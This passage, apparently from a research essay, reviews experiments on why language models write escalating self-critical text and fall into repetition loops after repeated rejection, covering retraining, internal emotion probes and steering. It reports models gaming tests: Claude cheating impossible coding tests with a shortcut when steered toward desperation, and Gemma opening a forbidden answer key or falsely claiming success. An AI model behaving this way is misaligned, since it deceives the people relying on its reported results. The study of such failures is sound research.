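Self-criticism could grow harsher because the model has learned a character from human accounts of long failure, which tend to build up in this way, or because a distress-like internal state strengthens with each failure. To help distinguish these explanations from a model only continuing the trend in its earlier remarks, researchers could delete the self-criticism from the log but keep every failed test. A model that was only continuing the trend should start again with a mild remark. If its first remark was already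 harsh, the failures themselves must have had an effect, through either the learned character or the internal state.

The ease of writing self-criticism does not predict that it will escalate. After the twentieth failure, "I am a fool" is as easy to write as "a monument to hubris", and probably easier.

### Which loops become news

People share self-critical loops because they are funny or disturbing, and have less reason to share a page of repeated file names, which is only a nuisance. The loops by later Gemini models appeared on forums where developers report faults. Press coverage of the 2025 cases gives little idea of how many there were, because most articles describe the same few posts. Android Authority covers three users. The AI Incident Database's entry on the episode, *Incident 1173* (2025), draws on three articles, all about Gemini's self-criticism.

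This kind of selection can make self-critical loops seem far more common than they are. If only one loop in 1,000 is self-critical, but users are 1,000 times as likely to share it as a dull one, about half of the loops that become public will be self-critical.

Such a bias could explain why self-critical loops seem common, but not why models respond differently to the same prompts. Soligo and colleagues found strong expressions of distress in Gemma and Gemini but not in the other families they tested. However, they scored the emotional tone of responses and did not count loops, so their results do not show how often a loop is about the model.

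We know of no study that has counted how often repeated text is about the model itself. Duan and colleagues sorted loops by whether they repeated digits or sentences, not by subject, and Google has not published a breakdown of its figure. The claim that repeated text is "often" about the model therefore rests on anecdotes, mostly about Gemini.

Researchers could label every sentence loop in a benchmark as being about the task, the model's progress or the model's own worth, and count each type without much difficulty. They would also need to include failed coding tasks, because LoopBench has only mathematics and logic problems, and all three of the widely reported Gemini cases began with code or technical files. Labelling the text just before each loop in the same way would show whether self-criticism is more common in loops than in the text the model could have copied.

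## What experiments show about training, internal states and self-critical text

Soligo and colleagues gave nine models the same tasks, rejected every answer, and scored how frustrated the replies sounded. They then retrained one of the models to change how frustrated it sounded. Two other research groups have since examined what happens inside a model when it keeps failing.

### Rejecting every answer

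The nine models were two sizes of Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Qwen3-32B, OLMo 3.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1. Most conversations began with a number puzzle that has no solution. In one, the goal is to make 156 from 4, 6, 25 and 100, using each number at most once and never producing 150 as an intermediate result. According to the prompt, the puzzle has a verified solution and the answer must end with it, both of which discourage the model from giving up.

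Other conversations began with a factual question (such as "What is the capital of France?"), a request for an opinion, or a prompt from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. After each answer, the user wrote something like "No, that's not right. Try again." The conversations lasted three, five or eight turns.

Each model wrote 4,000 replies at temperature 1. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, picked out the most negative quotation in each reply and rated it from 0 to 10. GPT-5-mini also rated 260 of the replies, and 78 per cent of its scores were within one point of the originals.

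This score measures frustration, not repetition. The judge's instructions were to ignore repeated attempts and long work, so a page of identical sums in a neutral tone should score 0. The two overlap only at the top of the scale, where the example of extreme emotion is "i am going insane" repeated four times. The score doesn't measure self-criticism either, because a complaint about the puzzle can count as much as an insult the model directs at itself.

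Some scores look wrong. The extract from a Qwen3-32B reply that scored 7 is a calm restatement of the rule about 150, and a Gemma reply containing "I feel terrible" scored 0. Such errors matter little for the main result because the model families differ so much. In the eight-turn conversations, over 70 per cent of Gemma 27B's runs scored 5 or more, compared with under 1 per cent for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma 27B's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth.

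The model families also used different words. Gemma's most frustrated replies favoured "struggling", "myself" and "breath", while Gemini's favoured "unacceptable" and "inexcusable". Claude's strongest expressions were "ugh" and "argh", and GPT-5.2 and OLMo used almost entirely technical language.

Models other than Google's may also respond this way. In an earlier, smaller test, Soligo and colleagues answered every attempt with "Incorrect." By the fifth turn, 34.2 per cent of replies from Gemma 27B and 20.3 per cent from Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal-instruct scored 5 or more. The Phi replies often broke down into garbled text.

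### Repetition in the most extreme replies

Some of the highest-scoring replies contain repetition. One Gemma 27B reply ends in 32 crying emoji, and another in a long string of sad-face emoticons. A retrained version of Gemma wrote nearly the same wrong sum several times, with "WRONG" and "OMG" in between.

A Gemini 2.5 Pro reply shows that the self-criticism and the loop can have different content. Gemini wrote that it was unable to write the program the user wanted, then began "This is a final" and continued with a string of "a" and "an". It could have ended the reply after saying it was unable to do the task, but it failed to stop. The repeated words had no meaning, although the reply scored 6 for frustration.

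Models outside the Gemma and Gemini families can also return to a failed step. In one extract, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried 6 × 25, noted that 150 was forbidden, and tried 6 × 25 again on the next attempt. Soligo and colleagues chose these extracts for their high scores, so they don't show how common loops were. Running a loop detector over the study's replies would measure the rate for each model family.

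### Rejection or an impossible task

To separate the effect of an unsolvable puzzle from that of a user who rejects every answer, Soligo and colleagues kept the puzzles but replaced the rejections with "Continue", "Okay" or "Go on". The average frustration score then stayed at about 1.7 from turn to turn for the puzzles and at about 0.2 for the WildChat requests. An unsolvable puzzle alone was therefore not enough to make frustration build up.

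Conversely, rejection led to frustrated replies even when the model could answer. A model the size of Gemma 27B can almost certainly name the author of *Romeo and Juliet*, but when a user kept rejecting its answer, it replied that it was "incredibly frustrated with myself for the repeated errors".

The WildChat requests are a less clean test, because not all of them have an answer. One is about a "De Monsa rule", which Claude and Grok both said they could not identify. In a single reply, Gemma 12B apologised for its string of errors and then invented a description of the rule as part of American copyright law.

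Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with Gemma 27B in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* and published the figures for each kind of task. They paired every conversation with a control that had the same task and number of turns but nothing meant to cause frustration. The scores are averages over 12 scenarios on the same 0–10 scale, but they are not directly comparable with the earlier scores because a different judge gave them.

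| Setting | Rejections | Score | Score in control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 4 | 4.58 | 0.33 | +4.25 |
| Impossible puzzles | 7 | 5.83 | 3.08 | +2.75 |
| A dismissive user who keeps changing the requirements | 7 | 3.17 | 1.00 | +2.17 |
| A distressed user in a crisis | 0 | 0.58 | 0.00 | +0.58 |

Four rejections of ordinary requests raised frustration more than seven rejections of impossible puzzles did. The impossible task itself had some effect, since the puzzle control scored 3.08 and the control for ordinary requests scored 0.33. But the tasks also differ in length and subject, and 12 scenarios are too few for a precise comparison.

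Given these results, the fallback explanation must change to cover self-critical text. A model working on an impossible puzzle has no correct continuation whatever the user writes, yet its frustration grows mainly when the user rejects its answers. Defenders of the explanation could reply that the model reaches a dead end only when someone rejects its answer, because until then it may treat a wrong answer as right. On that reading, the relevant dead end is a situation in which every attempt fails, and a question about Shakespeare can produce it as easily as an unsolvable puzzle. The Gemini coding cases fit this version, because failed tests play the same role as the user's rejections.

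### The effect of the model's own words

If a model's earlier self-criticism leads it to criticize itself more, hiding its earlier replies should reduce the self-criticism. Soligo and colleagues replaced each earlier reply with "[Previous response omitted]" and left the user's rejections in place. They also tried putting the whole history, including the model's replies, into a single user message.

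| Version of the puzzle conversation | Average score | Replies scoring 5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer rejected | 1.5 rising to 5.5 | about 80% by turn 5 |
| Neutral prompts instead of rejections | about 1.7 throughout | almost none |
| Answers rejected, earlier replies hidden | 1.7 rising to 3.4 | about 14% by turn 5 |
| Answers rejected, history in one message | 5.7 by turn 8 | 77% by turn 8 |

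Hiding the model's earlier replies removed most of the severe frustration, which supports the idea that copying from those replies amplifies it. But average frustration still doubled with the replies hidden, so repeated rejection also has an effect by itself.

However, the test hid every failed calculation along with the self-criticism, so the model had less evidence of how badly it was doing. Replacing only the emotional sentences and leaving the arithmetic would separate the two effects.

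In the single-message version, frustration rose just as far when the earlier replies appeared as quoted text as it did when they appeared as the model's own turns in the chat. This suggests that the content of the context matters more than its layout.

### Before and after post-training

All of these models can copy text from their context, so copying alone can't easily explain the very large differences between model families. But by the second turn each model is also responding to its own earlier replies, so a small initial difference could grow. A fair comparison would have every model continue from the same text.

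Soligo and colleagues did this with 20 conversations in which Gemma 27B had become highly frustrated. They cut ten puzzle conversations 20 tokens into the first emotional reply, before any emotional wording. They also cut all 20 conversations at the first emotional phrase. Claude rewrote the last, unfinished reply so that Gemma would not have the advantage of continuing its own phrasing. Base and instruct versions of Gemma, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo then each wrote 50 continuations from every cut.

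From the neutral start, 6 per cent of continuations by Gemma's instruct model scored 5 or more, compared with 2 per cent for its base model and 0 per cent for the instruct versions of Qwen and OLMo. All three base models showed some frustration when they continued from an emotional phrase. On the text questions, 14 per cent of continuations by OLMo's base model scored 5 or more, compared with 8 per cent for Gemma's and 5 per cent for Qwen's.

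Gemma was therefore not the base model that produced the most high scores on those questions. Pretraining seems to give all three families some tendency to write this way, which post-training strengthens in Gemma and weakens in the other two. This is good evidence that post-training affects self-critical text, and it fits the idea of a learned character. Soligo and colleagues had no access to Gemma's post-training data, so they could not identify which part of the training was responsible.

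The difference of six percentage points from a neutral start is much smaller than the difference across whole conversations. If each of eight replies had an independent 6 per cent chance of becoming highly frustrated, the chance of at least one such reply would be

1 − 0.94⁸

or about 39 per cent. More than 70 per cent of Gemma's eight-turn runs reached that level. The calculation is rough, partly because the 6 per cent comes from conversations that had already led to frustration once. Still, the gap is what we would expect if post-training makes the first frustrated remark more likely and the context then makes the next one more likely still.

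### Training with 280 pairs

Asking Gemma to stay calm helped only partly. Reassuring phrases in the prompts lowered its average score in three-turn conversations from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5 per cent of replies still scored 5 or more.

Soligo and colleagues next tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example responses. Training on 650 calm replies mixed with 500 ordinary examples did not reduce frustration, and training on a second set, written in the voice of an enthusiastic teacher, slightly increased it. The fine-tuned models wrote much longer replies, averaging 836 and 1,074 words in one test, compared with 447 before fine-tuning. Since the judge rates the most negative quotation it can find, a longer reply has more chances of a high score.

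Direct preference optimisation (DPO) worked far better. It trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. If π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model, c is the calm reply and f is the frustrated one, the loss for a pair is

L = −log σ(β[log(π(c) / π₀(c)) − log(π(f) / π₀(f))])

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) and β is a constant, here 0.1. The loss falls when the calm reply gains probability relative to the frustrated one. DPO can therefore make frustrated replies less likely directly, whereas fine-tuning on calm examples only shows the model what to write instead.

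Training the model once on 280 pairs cut the average share of replies scoring 5 or more for frustration from 35 to 0.3 per cent across the tests. All the pairs came from number puzzles, but frustration also fell in replies to factual questions and ordinary requests. Scores on mathematics, science and reasoning benchmarks did not drop, so the model had not simply learned to abandon hard problems.

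Of the 280 rejected replies, 247 scored 3 or 4 and only 33 scored 5 or more. The training therefore mostly discouraged moderate frustration, yet severe frustration almost disappeared. One possible reason is that severe replies usually develop from milder ones. Training could also have reduced negative language in general, regardless of whether milder replies come first.

The "calm" replies still contained many apologies. One that scored 0 includes "I am clearly still struggling with this puzzle" and "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase". The drop to 0.3 per cent therefore reflects less frustration, and the retrained model may criticise itself more often than that figure suggests.

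### Starting inside a spiral

The DPO-retrained model rarely produced frustrated text, but it did not reliably recover when its reply already contained some. Soligo and colleagues took replies with a frustration score of 7 or more, removed the last 200 tokens, paraphrased the rest, and had several models continue from there. The DPO model's continuations still scored 5 or more in 38 per cent of cases. The rate was higher for Gemma's original instruct model and about the same for its base model.

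The same network's rate of frustration rose from 0.3 per cent in normal conversations to 38 per cent when it started partway through a breakdown. This is the study's best support for inheritance. Post-training had removed most of the network's tendency to start a breakdown, but the context could still bring the frustration back.

However, a model is likely to continue a page of despair with more despair even if no phrase recurs. The other 62 per cent of continuations fell below 5, which also doesn't look like an advanced verbatim loop. Counting repeated strings in these continuations would show whether lock-in contributed to the failures to recover.

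Recovery was much easier when the task changed. At the end of each conversation, Jhaveri and colleagues asked Gemma an unrelated question about a refrigerator. Judged frustration fell to near zero, even though every rejection and apology was still in the context. This fits the view that the model produces self-critical text when it has no useful next step, since the new question gave it one. But Gemma was also starting a new reply, whereas the DPO model had to continue an unfinished one. An unrelated question placed in the middle of a breakdown would be a better test.

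### The same history with different training

Jhaveri and colleagues devised a more direct way to separate the effects of training from those of context. They used the original Gemma 27B to generate conversations with seven rejections, then gave the same histories, token for token, to the original and five fine-tuned versions and compared their next replies. The original model's replies scored 4.63 on average.

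| Further training | Change in frustration score | Change in rule-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions in a calm tone, with error checking | −1.47 | −18.5 points |
| Correct solutions in a neutral tone, with error checking | −0.68 | −16.3 points |
| Correct solutions in a calm tone, no error checking | −0.77 | −11.7 points |
| A joyful character | −2.02 | −29.2 points |
| Documents that present failure as normal | −1.19 | −39.1 points |

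Every version had the same apologies in its context to copy, and all wrote with less frustration than the original. Copying cannot explain these differences unless the training also changed how strongly each model copies. Teaching the model a joyful character reduced frustration the most, as the learned-character account would predict. Both that training and training on the documents about failure made the model worse at catching and repairing errors.

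The first three rows suggest that a calmer character may not be necessary. These models were trained on Gemma's own correct solutions to school mathematics problems, and a neutral tone helped too. In a separate test of how much rejection raised frustration, the calm and neutral versions did not differ significantly. Perhaps practice at correct work makes the model more likely to produce another step and less likely to apologize, but no one has tested this.

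Another result is evidence against simple copying. Jhaveri and colleagues put 32 examples of calm replies to complaints about failure into Gemma's context. The examples produced negative emotion, whereas a model that only continued its context should have replied calmly. The paper gives few details of this condition, so this result deserves less weight than the comparison of identical histories.

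Rule-breaking in the table means claiming success on an impossible puzzle, agreeing with a false claim, quitting, or opening a forbidden answer key. The original model's overall rate was 49 per cent after seven neutral turns and 65 per cent after seven rejections. Almost all of the increase came from opening the answer key, which rose by 38 percentage points. A model at a dead end may therefore take a forbidden shortcut if a tool offers one, so researchers studying loops need to control which other actions are possible.

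### Emotion before the first emotional word

Training can change a model's tone by making words such as "frustrated" less likely only near the output, or by changing the earlier processing that leads to those words. Soligo and colleagues tested which of these happened in Gemma by repeating their DPO training on selected layers. Training only the layers from 40 onwards had little effect, while training only layers 30 to 35 worked almost as well as training all of them.

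This makes a simple filter on emotional words unlikely. It is weaker evidence about an internal emotional state, because the middle layers could also determine whether the next sentence is an apology or a calculation. Changing that choice would reduce frustrated text whether or not anything like distress caused it.

They also looked for emotion inside the model with the logit lens, which converts the internal state at each layer into token scores. They listed about 1,200 tokens associated with anger, surprise, disgust, joy, fear and sadness. At each layer, they measured how many standard deviations the scores for these tokens were above or below their usual level in ordinary conversations. They then corrected for the tendency of all token scores to rise and fall together.

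In 12 highly frustrated conversations, the scores for every emotion except joy were already elevated 20 to 40 tokens before the first emotional word. The scores peaked at about 1.5 standard deviations in the original model, but at only about 0.5 when the researchers fed the same conversations to the DPO model. Both models read identical text, so the difference must come from how each one processes it.

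This experiment found a signal before the first emotional word, as an internal-state account predicts. But the logit lens detects words that the model is becoming likely to write, so the signal may reflect a word that is still several tokens away. For example, "I apologise for repeatedly" could make a negative word likely well before the model writes one. The measurements also do not show whether the signal makes the model less likely to stop.

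Other indicators agree only in part. Jhaveri and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise frustration and desperation in Gemma's activations. On the ordinary requests, the frustration classifier's score rose along with the judge's. On the impossible puzzles it didn't change significantly, even though the replies sounded highly frustrated. After the refrigerator question, the model gave raised ratings of its own negative emotion, although its replies had returned to normal. Jhaveri and colleagues interpret these results as a family of related states, but the poor agreement could also mean that each indicator tracks something different.

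### Changing the internal state directly

Researchers can test whether emotion representations affect a model's behaviour by adding them to its internal state or subtracting them, a method called steering. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*.

1. The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "desperate" and "calm".
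2. For each emotion they averaged the model's internal activations over its stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text. The result is a vector for that emotion.
3. While the model worked on a task, they added the vector to its internal state h:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the emotion vector, and α sets its size relative to the typical size of h. A negative α pushes the model away from the emotion.

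The tasks were seven programming problems with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model could exit by saying that the task was impossible, or it could cheat to pass the tests, which researchers call reward hacking. In one problem, it had to add up a list of numbers faster than the computer could manage. The numbers in every test list were evenly spaced, so a shortcut formula passed the tests but would give wrong answers for other lists.

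In an unsteered run, activity along the "desperate" vector rose with each failed test and fell after the shortcut worked. Steering showed that the vector could also change what the model did:

| Vector | Cheating at strength −0.1 | Cheating at strength +0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Desperate" | about 5% | about 70% |
| "Calm" | about 65% | about 10% |

This is strong evidence that a representation linked to emotion can make a model less likely to report that a task is impossible, which is part of what the internal-state account requires. The account also links the failure to stop with self-critical text, but in the example that Sofroniew and colleagues describe, steering towards "desperate" made the model cheat with no visible emotion. Steering away from "calm" made it cheat and also write more frantically, as in "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." The researchers did not measure how often either change caused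 a loop.

The vectors appear to represent the emotion relevant at each point in the text. Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign that the network's activity carries a persistent emotional state, but the model can recover earlier emotional information by attending to previous tokens. If Gemma works similarly, hiding its earlier replies would remove much of that information, which could explain why frustration then grew more slowly. In that case, it would be hard to distinguish copying from an internal state, because both would depend on the context.

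They stress that these representations do not imply any subjective experience.

Results from Gemma are less clear. A rise of one standard deviation in either its frustration or its desperation classifier score predicted about 1.3 times the odds of rule-breaking. But when Jhaveri and colleagues steered Gemma towards desperation, rule-breaking fell slightly, by about as much as when they steered in a random direction. They steered Gemma only slightly, so this is weak evidence against a causal role for desperation.

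Jhaveri and colleagues also review a study more closely related to repetition, in which Han, Chalmers and Izmailov found a direction in model activations that tracks how well things are going relative to the model's goals. Steering the model along this direction changed the tone of its text, its confidence, and how often it backtracked or refused harmless requests. Backtracking can lead to a loop, so a single internal direction may influence both the tone of a reply and how many times the model retries.

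Tagliabue, Dung and Berg found a "pain direction" in 25 base and instruction-trained models that responds to harm aimed at the model, including repeated rejection of its work. Berg and Kaiser tested whether internal positive or negative emotion reliably affected later choices in seven models. They found no such effect in two, including Gemma 3 27B, the model with the most distressed replies. Expressed distress is therefore a poor guide to whether internal emotion affects a model's behaviour.

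### Two answers instead of none

A case from Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that signs of distress can appear when a model has too many answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes "answer thrashing", a kind of conflicted reasoning that occurred during training. The text showed apparent distress, and features associated with panic and frustration were active. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that researchers have linked to a concept.

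The LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.6 is driven* includes a comment by Claude on the case. According to the comment, the model computes the correct answer, a memorised wrong answer overrides it, and the model writes "I think a demon has possessed me". The comment is a model's summary of a document about itself, so it is weaker evidence than the system card.

The probabilities in such a conflict would differ from those at a dead end. If two answers have a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 1 bit, compared with about 2.8 bits in the invented dead end with eight candidates. The model would always have a plausible next step, but it would have trouble staying with one answer. Suppose the memorised answer is slightly more likely whenever the model writes a conclusion, and the computed one is slightly more likely whenever it checks its work. Greedy decoding could then alternate between them indefinitely.

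If this is what happened, a model can produce text that sounds distressed even when it has a viable next action. Such text may follow conflict or perceived error more generally, and a user's rejection of a correct answer would create a similar conflict. Suppressing the panic and frustration features while leaving both answers in the context would help test whether those features contribute to the alternation.

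The released model was usually much calmer. Anthropic scored about 2,400 simulated conversations and found that Opus 4.6 generally stayed composed and expressed less negative emotion than Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 sometimes criticised itself mildly after failing a task. In one conversation, it wrote "That inconsistency is on me" after giving inconsistent answers.
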